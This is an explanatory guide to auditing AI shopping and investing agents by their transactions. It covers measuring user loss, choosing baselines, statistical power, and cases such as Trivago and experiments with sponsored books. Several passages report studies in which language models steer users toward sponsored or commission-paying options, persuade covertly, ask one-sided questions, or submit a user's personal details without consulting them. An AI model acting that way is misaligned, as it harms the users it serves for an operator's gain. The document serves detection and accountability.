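# Auditing shopping and investing agents by their transactions: how to test whether they serve their users

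## What an audit by transactions examines, and why agents need one

Shopping and investing agents are AI systems that select products, place orders or trade securities on a person's behalf, with or without their final approval. An agent's operator, the company that runs it, may earn money from particular sellers, brokers or funds. An audit by transactions tests whether those earnings bias the agent's choices. The auditor examines what users asked for, what the shops or exchanges offered and what the agent bought, and needs no access to the agent's internal workings.

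Suppose a user asks an agent for a specific desk lamp. Two shops sell the identical lamp with the same delivery and return terms, one for €30 and the other for €34. The more expensive shop pays the agent's operator a 15% commission, and the cheaper one pays nothing. If the agent orders the €34 lamp, the operator earns €5.10 and the user is €4 worse off.

Or suppose a user tells an agent to buy 200 shares of a company, and the agent's operator is also the broker. One trading firm would sell the shares at $50.00 each and another at $50.02. The second firm pays brokers a fifth of a cent per share for sending it orders. Choosing that firm earns the operator 40 cents and costs the user an extra $4.

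Neither user is likely to notice, because they see the lamp or the shares that the agent bought but not the option it passed over. Steering is a systematic shift of choices toward options that benefit the operator or the marketplace at the user's expense. A single bad choice is weak evidence of steering, since even an agent with no commercial interest will sometimes miss the cheaper listing or misread a delivery date. It generally takes many transactions to distinguish steering from ordinary error.

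### What agents buy and trade in late 2026

Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It combines the company's Alexa+ assistant with Rufus, a shopping assistant that had served over 300 million customers the year before. According to Amazon's description, updated on October 29, 2026, a customer can tell the agent to buy a pair of headphones once they are 30% off, and it will then place the order with the default payment method. It can also add healthy children's snacks to the cart every month or buy from another company's shop through its Buy for Me feature.

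These tasks give the agent very different amounts of discretion. With the headphones, the user has already picked the product and the agent only watches the price. With the snacks, the agent picks the product and the user reviews the cart before paying. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) draws a similar distinction between assistance, where the AI offers a shortlist for the consumer to choose from, and delegation, where the AI selects one product and the consumer only approves the purchase. Under delegation, the user has less to compare and so is less likely to catch a poor choice.

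*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) introduced Google's Universal Commerce Protocol on January 11, 2026. This open standard connects agents to shops by giving shopping interfaces, businesses and payment providers a common language for handling a purchase. Google followed it in May with a Universal Cart that works across retailers and across services such as Search and Gemini (Google, *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*). Checkout through the protocol is open only to participating merchants in the United States, according to Google's help page.

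ChatGPT matters here mainly as an adviser that carries advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the company offered ads in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. In-chat purchasing has had more setbacks. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that the operator of one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchant's own checkout.

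In investing, Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage to customers' agents on May 27. The customer funds a separate account, and the agent can spend only what that account holds. The Decoder reported that a connected agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, can read balances and order history and trade on its own, at first only in stocks. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the company also has its own agents, which appear in its app beside the outside ones, and it turns trade approvals on by default.

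### How money can bend a choice

Advertising is the most familiar route. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) tells sellers that existing sponsored campaigns on Amazon are automatically eligible to appear in conversations with Alexa for Shopping, and that Alexa can complete the transaction. Most ad campaigns at OpenAI use per-click bidding or bidding optimised for an outcome such as a sale, and annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Under both kinds of bidding, what the user does after seeing the ad affects what the advertiser is willing to pay.

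An affiliate commission is a payment for a referral that ends in a sale. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such payments in the external tools that agents call on servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). This is a lower bound, because they could not query another 159,724 servers that required credentials. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads during testing, the company running the server had inserted the ads, mostly as unlabelled affiliate links. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and roughly 65% of the links hid their destination. An agent can therefore pass on a recommendation with no sign in its input that someone paid for it.

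Transaction fees can influence an agent less visibly, because no seller has to ask for special treatment. Amazon takes a referral fee from sellers on its marketplace. In January 2026, it cut that fee in Europe from 15% to 8% for home products priced up to €20. It currently charges no commission when its assistant refers a customer to an outside shop, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales*. Amazon therefore earns a fee on a blanket sold on its marketplace but not on a similar blanket sold elsewhere. In Guo and colleagues' economic model, the platform also earns commissions only on the products it hosts. However, they assume that the delegated agent always selects the consumer's best option, which an auditor has to test.

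Trading firms pay brokers a similar fee, called payment for order flow, for sending them customers' orders. Finally, the operator may sell products itself. A retailer with its own brand of batteries, or an asset manager with its own funds, keeps the margin on each sale, so it has an interest in the choice even without outside payment.

An operator's revenue source can show that the operator has a motive to bias its agent, but not that the agent is biased. An operator that earns commissions may still run an agent that ignores them, perhaps because the operator fears losing its users' trust.

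### Three parties and two routes

Every transaction involves a user, an operator and a marketplace, meaning the shop, platform or exchange in which the agent acts. Sometimes one company fills two roles. Amazon is both operator and marketplace when Alexa for Shopping buys from Amazon's own store. When a Robinhood customer connects Claude, Anthropic operates the agent and Robinhood supplies the trading platform. If the customer uses one of Robinhood's agents instead, Robinhood is both operator and marketplace.

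The agent handling a purchase can also change partway through. If a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Gemini, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). An auditor who recorded only the final order would not know whether Google's agent or Walmart's had added an unneeded accessory. PYMNTS also reports that Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, which makes it harder for its customers to use an independent agent.

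An operator can steer users through the agent. It might instruct the model to prefer partners, train it on examples that do so, or remove rival products from the list before the model receives it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how the agent's clarifying questions can also steer users. For example, an agent that asks about style but never about budget has already biased the search.

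The marketplace can also steer purchases by influencing the agent from outside. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, defines commercial steering to include ranking, page design, pricing and the presentation of information, wherever these shift a shopper toward outcomes that the platform or seller favours. Steering doesn't require false statements, and the benchmark uses only true information, varying its order, prominence and timing. An agent can still choose the worse product even when its operator has no stake in the purchase. The affiliate links that Pouryousef and colleagues found are also an outside influence when an independent company runs the tool server.

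Controlled experiments have shown that some models favour sponsors, but a bad purchase in the real world could come from either the agent or the marketplace. To tell which, the auditor has to vary one while holding the other fixed, for example by sending several agents to the same shop, or the same agent to several shops. This may be impossible where one company runs both the agent and the marketplace, but the distinction may also matter less there, since the company gains either way.

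### What the auditor sees

In the best case, the auditor has the user's request, the options then available with their prices and terms, the agent's choice and the final bill. Sometimes the auditor also has a later result, such as a return, a complaint or a fund's performance. The auditor usually does not see the model's weights (the numerical values learned in training), the operator's hidden instructions, the agent's intermediate reasoning or the contracts that govern payments.

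An auditor who demands all of that may be refused, because operators tend to treat it as a trade secret. Operators can also change an instruction overnight. Even an auditor who gets access may not see the part that matters. Pouryousef and colleagues read the source code of 49 tool packages whose operators inserted ads, and in 22 of them the affiliate links came from a remote system that the researchers could not inspect.

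Even with full access to an agent's instructions and weights, an auditor could not measure the harm to users. An auditor who finds an instruction to mention partner products first still doesn't know how many users then bought one, or how much more they paid. Users can also be harmed when the instructions are unbiased, if the list of products given to the model is already skewed. Weights are even harder to interpret than instructions, and there is no established method for using them to estimate how many euros users lose per purchase.

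Transactions do provide that estimate, and auditors can also use them to check companies' public promises. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and always appear labelled and separate from them. An observer can confirm the labelling by looking at the screen, but testing whether ads influence the answers requires a comparison with what ChatGPT would have written without advertisers. Users of the free tier can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads. Even identical answers would not prove that advertisers have no influence, because a company could in principle favour them in both groups.

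A loss to the user does not prove that the agent steered them. In Guo and colleagues' model, an assistant that ranks products perfectly can still leave some consumers worse off. Seeing a cheaper, inferior product second on the shortlist makes the better product's price stand out, so these consumers switch to the cheaper one.

### The statistics in plain words

An audit needs to compare the agent's choice with a counterfactual, the choice it would have made for the same request without the suspected incentive. Nobody can observe this directly for a purchase that has already happened, and substitutes can mislead. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. They read the figure as a sign that the assistant may push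 people to spend. That is possible, but people with long shopping lists may also be more likely to open an assistant. The counterfactual here is what the same shoppers would have spent without Sparky, which the 35% figure does not show.

An experiment can test more directly whether a commission affects the agent's choice. In a simulated shop, an auditor could offer two lamps of equal price and quality. For each of 100 requests, the auditor tosses one coin to decide which lamp pays the operator a commission and another to decide which lamp comes first on the page. The null hypothesis is that the commission makes no difference, so the agent should pick the lamp with the commission about half the time. In this hypothetical example, the agent picks it 61 times.

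The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 3.5%. It is easy to misread this as a 3.5% chance that the agent is innocent, but that chance would also depend on how common steering was to begin with. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. For 61 picks out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 70%, so the commission might have a trivial effect or a large one. (The 95% describes the method: over many repeated audits, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.)

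An auditor who reports steering whenever the p-value falls below 5% will raise a false alarm in up to one in twenty audits of agents that do not steer. Power is the probability that an audit detects steering of a given size. If an agent has a 60% chance of picking the paying lamp on each request, an audit with 100 requests will detect the steering slightly less than half the time, and one with 300 requests will detect it more than nine times in ten. Finding no steering in a small audit is therefore weak evidence that the agent is loyal.

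These figures don't yet measure harm, because the two lamps cost the same and a user who received the sponsored one lost nothing. To find a loss, the auditor would have to raise the sponsored lamp's price and record how much more the agent will pay for it.

### The order of work

The auditor first defines the user's interest and the loss to be measured, because a cheaper product is not always better. The auditor then chooses a baseline, which is the choice or price against which to judge each transaction. Next, the auditor runs controlled purchases in a simulated market, because a commission can be switched on and off only there. Test accounts and volunteers' records then show whether patterns found in the simulation also appear in live services.

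The auditor compares trades with market prices at the moment of the order, and compares fund choices on costs and risks over a longer period. Where an experiment is impossible, the auditor looks for favouritism in existing records. The auditor needs to set the sample size and the rule for reporting steering before the main data come in, usually with the help of a small pilot. The last step is to judge what the result supports, which depends heavily on which explanations other than payment the comparison has ruled out.

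## Define the user's interest and the loss to be measured

Before an auditor can show that an agent cost its user something, the auditor has to settle what counts as a cost. User loss, which economists also call regret, is the value to the user of the best available option minus the value of the option the agent chose:

loss = U(best available option) − U(chosen option)

U stands for utility, which is how much an option is worth to this user minus everything they pay for it. The loss is zero when the agent picks the best option and positive when it picks a worse one.

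Suppose a user wants headphones and cares about sound, battery life and total cost. Three pairs are for sale, and a review site scores the sound and battery life of each out of 10. The user would pay €10 for each point of sound and €5 for each point of battery life.

| Headphones | Price | Delivery | Sound | Battery | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €95 | €5 | 8 | 6 | 80 + 30 − 100 = €10 |
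| Y | €110 | free | 8 | 7 | 80 + 35 − 110 = €5 |
| Z | €89 | €12 | 6 | 6 | 60 + 30 − 101 = −€11 |

X is the best option. The user loses €5 if the agent buys Y and €21 if it buys Z. An auditor who compared only the listed prices would have mistaken Z for the best option.

Buying nothing is also an option, worth €0 here. Z leaves the user worse off than buying nothing, while Y leaves them €5 better off, though X would have been better still. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) sets separate tests for recommendations that harm the user and for those that merely fall short of the best. An audit for steering needs the stricter comparison with the best option, because an operator can profit from purchases that users are still glad they made.

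Loss is never negative, so honest mistakes do not cancel out, and even an unbiased agent that makes mistakes will have a positive average loss.

The definition also takes the offers as given. In the model by Guo and colleagues, users of the delegated agent have zero loss by assumption, yet some end up worse off than before the agent existed because prices changed in response to it. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, found a similar conflict in a simulated market with two subscription sellers. An AI buyer with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, against 69% for one that instead saw each contract's verified total cost. Ning then worked out which prices and fee descriptions would suit the sellers facing each buyer. In the worst case for consumers, they kept 33 units of value after payment with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. That ranking is uncertain, since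 resampling the scenarios sometimes reversed it. But a transaction audit would miss such an effect because it compares the agent's choice only with offers that sellers actually made.

### Measures that need little knowledge of the user's tastes

Measuring the loss as the price gap on an identical item requires the fewest assumptions. The auditor needs to know only that the two items are the same, including delivery and return terms, and that the user would rather pay less. This works best for shares, since shares of a company's common stock are interchangeable.

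Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this with flights in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 language models act as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When the choice was between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at almost twice the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

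Such rates don't show how much users lose unless the price gap is reported with them. If the cheap ticket costs €100, an agent that picks a €200 ticket 28% of the time costs its users an average of €28 per booking, while one that picks a €102 ticket 83% of the time costs them €1.66. The main weakness of the price gap is that it cannot detect steering between products that differ, and most shopping is a choice between such products.

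For those, the auditor can compare the purchase with the user's own words. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on simulated bookings. The user wanted the cheapest option that met a requirement, such as a nonstop flight. Without any pressure from the platform, the agents booked the cheapest option in 14% of runs even though it didn't meet the requirement. In another 11% they booked a more expensive option with a higher rating, and in 9% an upgrade with a feature the user hadn't asked for. Moving the higher-rated option to the top of the page with a sponsored label raised its share only from 11% to 12%.

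A breach can be buying an extra the user did not want or leaving out one the user did want, and an auditor who counts only the unwanted purchases will overstate the harm. When Liu's simulated platform ticked an optional extra in advance, agents bought it for 11.3% of the users who did not want it, up from none. But they also forgot it less often for users who did want it (22% of the time, down from 40%). Breaches can also involve personal information. In 22% of the ordinary runs, the agent submitted a personal detail that the user had asked to be consulted about.

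There is no obvious way to measure a breach of the user's request in euros, and a vague request is hard to breach. For example, a request for headphones under €120 allows the agent to buy X, Y or Z.

Z is still a bad choice, because X dominates it: X costs €1 less in total, sounds better and has the same battery life. This holds however the user weighs sound against battery life, unless the auditor has left out something else the user cares about, such as colour.

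Agents sometimes choose dominated options even when no one is paying them to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. Their successors in the study made fewer such errors. People also choose dominated options. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm whose health plans differed only in premiums and in how much of the bill the patient paid. Most chose a dominated plan.

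So a dominated choice shows that the user lost something, but not why. An operator could also easily escape this test by promoting products with one small advantage and a high price. Y, for example, is not dominated, because its battery is one point better than X's.

### Measures that depend on tastes or later behaviour

To say whether Y was a bad purchase, the auditor needs a utility function, meaning a rule that converts sound, battery life and money into one number. Y costs €10 more than X and offers one more point of battery life. At €5 a point, the user who receives Y loses €5. At €15 a point, Y is the better buy by €5, and an agent that chose X would have made the mistake. (For a fund, the auditor would have to weigh fees against risk in the same way.)

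Asking users for these weights is not fully reliable, because many people have not formed them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they imagined buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before they could answer. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The weights therefore depend partly on what the agent chose to show. An agent that explained the merits of wool only when the sponsored sweater was woollen would affect both the purchase and the standard the auditor used to judge it.

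Returning a product suggests that a user did not want it, and buying it again suggests that they did. This evidence rests on the strongest assumptions of all, because it requires users to know what they missed and to act on it. The user who paid €34 for the lamp in the earlier example has a good lamp and no reason to send it back. Others keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance. A repeat purchase is even weaker evidence if the agent also placed the second order.

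### A shift in choices is not yet a harm

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both what people chose and whether they valued it afterwards. Their two experiments had 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books in the United States. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored.

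The search placement group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The chat placement group used a language model that also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The chat persuasion group used the same chat interface, but the model was told to persuade participants to choose a sponsored book. A fourth group faced the same persuasion with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in a fifth the model was told to hide its intent. The researchers assigned each chat participant one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

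Participants then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
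| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Persuasion nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with search placement, and the label did not reduce that share by a statistically significant amount. Only 22% of the chat persuasion group reported noticing any bias. This is strong evidence that a model instructed to persuade can change what people choose.

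The evidence on harm is much weaker. No two groups differed significantly in how often they kept the book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, since participants kept books they had been talked into at least as often as others kept their own picks. That may be right, but the data are also consistent with some harm. The share of participants who kept their book was 4.6 percentage points higher with chat persuasion than with search placement, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 13.8. Suppose persuasion changed the choices of the 39 in 100 people by which the two groups differ and had no effect on the rest. The lower end of the interval would then mean that those 39 became about 12 percentage points less likely to keep their book.

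The experiment's design also made harm unlikely. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others, and participants did not pay for them. If the model moves a reader from one good novel to another, the reader loses little. But a shop that promotes its most profitable products may well promote worse or more expensive ones.

A $1 alternative also misses some losses. Suppose a reader would have valued their own pick at $8 and values the sponsored book at $3. They would keep either book rather than take the $1 alternative, so their choice doesn't reveal the $5 loss.

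Persuasion may also temporarily raise the value people place on a book, just when the researchers measure it. The second decision is a partial check on this. After the explanation, 32.4% of the chat persuasion group and 31.8% of the search group kept their books, so the small gap between them had almost vanished. The sales talk may have made the book more appealing until participants learned the truth, or participants may have resented the manipulation and given up books they would have enjoyed. The decline in the chat placement group is weak evidence of resentment, because the model had not promoted any book to that group.

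Satisfaction ratings can't replace a measure of the user's loss. Participants rated the overall experience higher with chat persuasion than with search (4.16 versus 3.85 out of 5), but they were no more confident that their book suited them.

An agent can also harm users without changing which products they buy. If it buys every user exactly the lamp they named, but always from the more expensive shop, users overpay while each lamp's market share stays the same.

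An auditor with a budget for volunteers can measure value more finely. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had 362 people choose a live event in New York and then decide between a ticket and sums of cash from $0 to $50, in steps of $5. One participant in 20 received the ticket or the cash, whichever they had chosen at a randomly drawn sum, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. On average, people who searched by chat alone valued their event at $24.97, those who used only filters at $27.93, and those who had both at $30.44. Only the difference between chat alone and the combination was statistically significant.

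That experiment had no sponsor, but its method would suit an audit of sponsorship. The auditor could randomly give some volunteers an agent with a commercial incentive and others the same agent without one. The difference between the groups' average valuations would estimate the loss in dollars, and the auditor would not need to know which option was best for anyone. To keep the sales talk from inflating the valuations, the auditor could ask for them some time after the conversation.

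### One record, two users

Without such evidence, even a complete record of a purchase may not reveal whether it harmed the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows this with two simulated users who want headphones for at most 160. They choose between two pairs, each scored out of 10 for comfort, battery life and a third feature.

| Headphones | Price | Further feature | Comfort | Battery | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 |
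|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0.760 | 0.530 |
| B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.525 | 0.801 |

User 1 gives the further feature a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. User 2 swaps the first two weights. The value of a pair is the weighted average of its scores, divided by 10, minus a penalty (here 11/400, or 0.0275) if it is the more expensive pair. For user 1, the value of B is therefore 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.0275, or about 0.525.

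The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully answer comfort, and the agent recommends B to both. This is the right choice for user 2. User 1 loses 0.235, because the agent never asked about the feature they care about most, and A is much better on that feature. The auditor's record of the catalogue, question, answer and order is the same for both users.

Collecting more records of this kind does not help. If 100 users leave the same record and each resembles one of these two, their average loss could be anything from 0 to 0.235.

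The accompanying experiment tested whether a commercial incentive leads a model to ask such one-sided questions. One model wrote a question for the user, and a second model recommended a product without knowing which was sponsored. The 40 test cases covered four product types and used simulated users whose weights were fixed in advance. The second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions.

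A mild incentive did not change the recommendation in any of the 40 cases. The model that wrote the questions was told that the platform gained from one product but that the model should remain helpful, and in 39 cases it still asked about both features on which the products differed. Even if the cases were independent, zero changes would be compatible with a true rate of changed recommendations of up to about 7%. These cases were all variations on one template, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent cases would be.

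Explicitly instructing the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's raised the share of sponsored recommendations to 70%. The users' average utility fell by 0.055 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.083). Twelve cases were worse, none were better and 28 were the same. This shows that selective questions can cause harm, but it does not show that commercial assistants ask them.

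Replacing the recommending model with a simple statistical rule left the loss almost unchanged, so the model was not at fault. An AI judge examined 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, including five in which the user lost more than 0.05. The judge also flagged that none of the 20 conversations had covered the trade-off between the products. An auditor with access to conversations can therefore look for missing questions, but a missing question does not prove harm. The agent also failed to ask user 2 about the further feature, and user 2 lost nothing.

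An auditor can also calculate the worst case. In the headphone example, a user who cared only about the further feature would also have answered comfort or called it a tie, and would have lost 0.53 by getting B. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests a rule that approves a recommendation only if no user who gave the same answer could lose more than 0.05. The rule approved a recommendation in 34 of 40 cases after neutral questions and in 16 of 40 after one-sided ones. The sponsored product was best for the user in 16 cases, but after one-sided questions the rule approved a recommendation in only four of these. An auditor using a rule this cautious would accuse many agents that had served their users well.

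Auditors therefore cannot identify some steering from transactions alone. The experiment could detect the shift toward sponsored products because each product was sponsored in half of the cases, so users' tastes could not explain the rise from 40% to 70%. If a real operator always favours B, a high share of purchases for B might mean that the agent steers users to B, or that many of them care about comfort.

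To measure a shift toward favoured products as a loss, the auditor needs evidence of users' preferences that the agent did not shape. The evidence could come from questions the auditor asks before the conversation, from purchases the same people made without the agent, or from cash valuations like those that Allu and Kagan collected. Without it, the auditor can still report losses from price gaps and dominated choices, and can list cases where the agent went against what users asked for. The auditor can report any other shift only as a change in what people bought, because its value to them is unknown.

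## Choose what to compare the agent with

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular vacuum cleaner. Five shops sell it on identical terms, for €200, €206, €212, €230 and €252. The agent buys it for €212 from a shop that pays the agent's operator a commission. Whether that was a good purchase depends on what the auditor compares it with.

| Baseline | Price | The €212 purchase was |
|---|---|---|
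| Best available offer | €200 | €12 worse |
| A shop picked at random | €220 on average | €8 better |
| The user's usual shop | €230 | €18 better |
| The same agent with no commission | €206 | €6 worse |

The last row assumes that the auditor repeated the request several times with the commission switched off and that the agent always chose the €206 shop. All four figures are correct, so the operator could truthfully advertise that its agent saved this user €18, and a regulator could reply that the user overpaid by €12. The commission accounts for €6 of that €12, and the agent would have lost the user the other €6 anyway through ordinary error.

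An auditor who picks the baseline after seeing the prices can therefore reach almost any verdict. There are six main candidates:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Data needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option at that moment | How much did the user lose? | Every offer at the time, including hidden ones | Too harsh: counts honest mistakes and ignores unrecorded quality |
| Random or rule-based chooser | Does the agent beat a shopper with little or no skill? | The same list of offers | Random choice is too lenient; "always the cheapest" is too harsh |
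| User's earlier or unaided choice | Is the user better off with the agent? | Purchase history, or similar people without the agent | Too lenient if the user shops badly |
| Other agents | Does this agent differ from its rivals? | The same request and offers at the same time | Too lenient if the rivals share its bias |
| Same agent, incentive removed | Did the incentive change the choice? | A way to switch the incentive off | Too lenient: misses bias that stays when the incentive goes |
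| What the adviser buys for itself | Does the adviser follow its own advice? | The adviser's own purchases | Too lenient if the adviser is sincerely wrong; too harsh if its needs differ |

To show steering, an auditor ideally compares the agent with both the best available option and the same agent without the incentive. The first comparison measures the user's loss, and the second shows how much of that loss the incentive caused. The other baselines help when one of these is unavailable, or when the auditor wants to know whether people should use the agent at all.

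### The best offer and the average offer

A court case about Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one booking site's offer in large green type. Booking sites bid for consumers' clicks and paid Trivago the amount they had bid each time someone clicked on their offer. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), Australia's consumer regulator argued in the Federal Court that the green display implied the offer was either the cheapest for that hotel or better in some other way. The judge agreed and found the display misleading. Three appeal judges upheld the decision in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020).

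Experts for both sides analysed Trivago's records for four cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. They agreed that the top offer cost more than the cheapest one in 66.8% of hotel listings. This is a share of listings, not of bookings, and the cheapest offer could be one that Trivago never displayed, for example because the booking site had bid too little.

Trivago looks much better against other baselines. Its top offer was usually not the cheapest, but it was within 1% of the cheapest in 63.1% of listings and within 10% in 88.7%. According to Trivago's expert, the computer scientist David Parkes, the top offer cost less than the average of all offers in about 86.5% of listings. Someone choosing at random would pay that average over many purchases, so Trivago's ranking usually beat random choice.

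Trivago argued that it had not selected top offers primarily for the fee, because its algorithm gave price the most weight. Parkes, who had the algorithm's weights, changed each input in turn to see how the winning offer changed. He put the relative importance of price at 45.5% to 60.0% and of the fee at 33.8% to 44.8%. The regulator's expert, Victor Bajanov, instead trained a statistical model to predict from the records which offer had won. He got 52.9% to 59.2% for the fee and at most 1.0% for price.

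These results conflict less than they seem to. The experts agreed that the prices for a hotel were often close together. A much more expensive offer would probably have lost on price, so an analyst who varies the price will find that it matters a great deal. Among offers at nearly the same price, the fee tended to decide the winner, so price explains little about which offers actually won.

The judges did not need to choose between the two methods. Under the promise, a more expensive offer could take the top position only if it was better in some other way, so the cases that mattered were those in which the top offer was not the cheapest. Both experts agreed that the fee explained the selection in these cases more than any other factor did.

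Trivago also objected that Bajanov's model examined outcomes and ignored the algorithm's code. The appeal judges saw no good reason why outcomes could not support conclusions about how the algorithm worked. Their view is encouraging for auditing agents by their transactions, but Bajanov had every booking site's bid, which an outside auditor will rarely get.

Trivago also argued that the more expensive offer might be the better one. Its algorithm used no information about the rooms, but Trivago said the bids supplied this information indirectly, because a site with an attractive offer turns more clicks into bookings and can afford to bid more. Parkes examined 85 listings from 2019 in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one on display. In 87% of them, the two offers differed in something besides price, such as free cancellation or breakfast, and the statistically significant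 differences favoured the top offer.

The court was not persuaded. Neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and a site may bid more just because it earns a higher margin. Parkes had not estimated what the extras were worth to consumers, and his comparison left out the offers that Trivago hid.

The court could find the display misleading without valuing extras such as breakfast, but the size of the loss depends on their value. In the penalty judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the parties estimated that consumers had paid about A$37 million more over nearly three years by booking through top offers that were not the cheapest, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. The judge inferred that nearly all of these consumers would otherwise have clicked on the cheapest offer, and imposed penalties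 of A$44.7 million. But Trivago had no precise record of room types and amenities, so the estimate includes no value for extras, even where someone paid A$5 more for free cancellation and may have got a fair deal.

Trivago gained more than its users lost. It collected at least A$53 million more in fees than it would have if the same people had clicked on the cheapest offers. Booking sites paid for every click, but at the sites that reported bookings, only about 3% of clicks led to one. An auditor therefore cannot use the operator's extra income as an estimate of the users' loss.

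The auditor also has to find out which offers existed when the agent chose. Trivago stored prices for up to four hours and asked booking sites for a fuller list only when a consumer clicked for more deals. That list could contain a cheaper room that Trivago did not know about when it ranked the offers. Similarly, an auditor who checks shops an hour after a purchase may blame the agent for missing a discount that did not yet exist.

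If the auditor cannot tell which option was best, they can compare the agent's choice with that of a simple rule, such as picking the cheapest product that meets every requirement the user stated. Anyone can recompute the rule's choice, but the rule ignores preferences the user did not mention. Comparing the agent with random choice is most useful for judging how often it picks favoured options. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, random picking would have produced about 20% sponsored choices, only slightly fewer than the ordinary search group made.

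### What the user would have done alone

An agent that doesn't choose the best option may still choose something better than its user would have bought without it. In *Is conflicted investment advice better than no advice?*, Chalmers and Reuter (2020) studied whether this was true of brokers in a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities.

Less experienced investors were more likely to choose a broker, so comparing the brokers' clients with other members of the plan would have been misleading. But new members could use a broker only in some years. Chalmers and Reuter predicted which members would want a broker, so they could compare those likely to want one who joined while brokers were available with similar people who joined when they were not.

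The value of the advice depended on what else the plan offered. At first the plan had brokers but no target-date funds, which shift toward more cautious investments as a chosen retirement year approaches. The brokers helped inexperienced members take on market risk, which long-term savers generally need for their money to grow. They also recommended options that paid them higher commissions.

The plan later removed the brokers and added target-date funds, and similar new members mostly chose those funds. In the 2012 version of their paper, Chalmers and Reuter reported that these members' portfolios compared favourably with those of similar people who had access to a broker. So conflicted advice can be better for inexperienced people than choosing alone from a difficult menu, but worse than a simple ready-made option.

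An auditor could copy this design if an operator launched its agent for some customers before others. The auditor would compare people who already had the agent and were likely to use it with similar people who did not have it yet. Data on a user's own earlier purchases is easier to obtain for comparison, but prices change, and people may start using an agent just when they start buying different things.

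This baseline makes the agent look better than it is whenever users would have chosen badly. Most of the employees whom Bhargava and colleagues studied chose a health plan that was worse than another they were offered. An agent could direct such employees to a mediocre plan that paid its operator, and they would still do better than if they had chosen for themselves.

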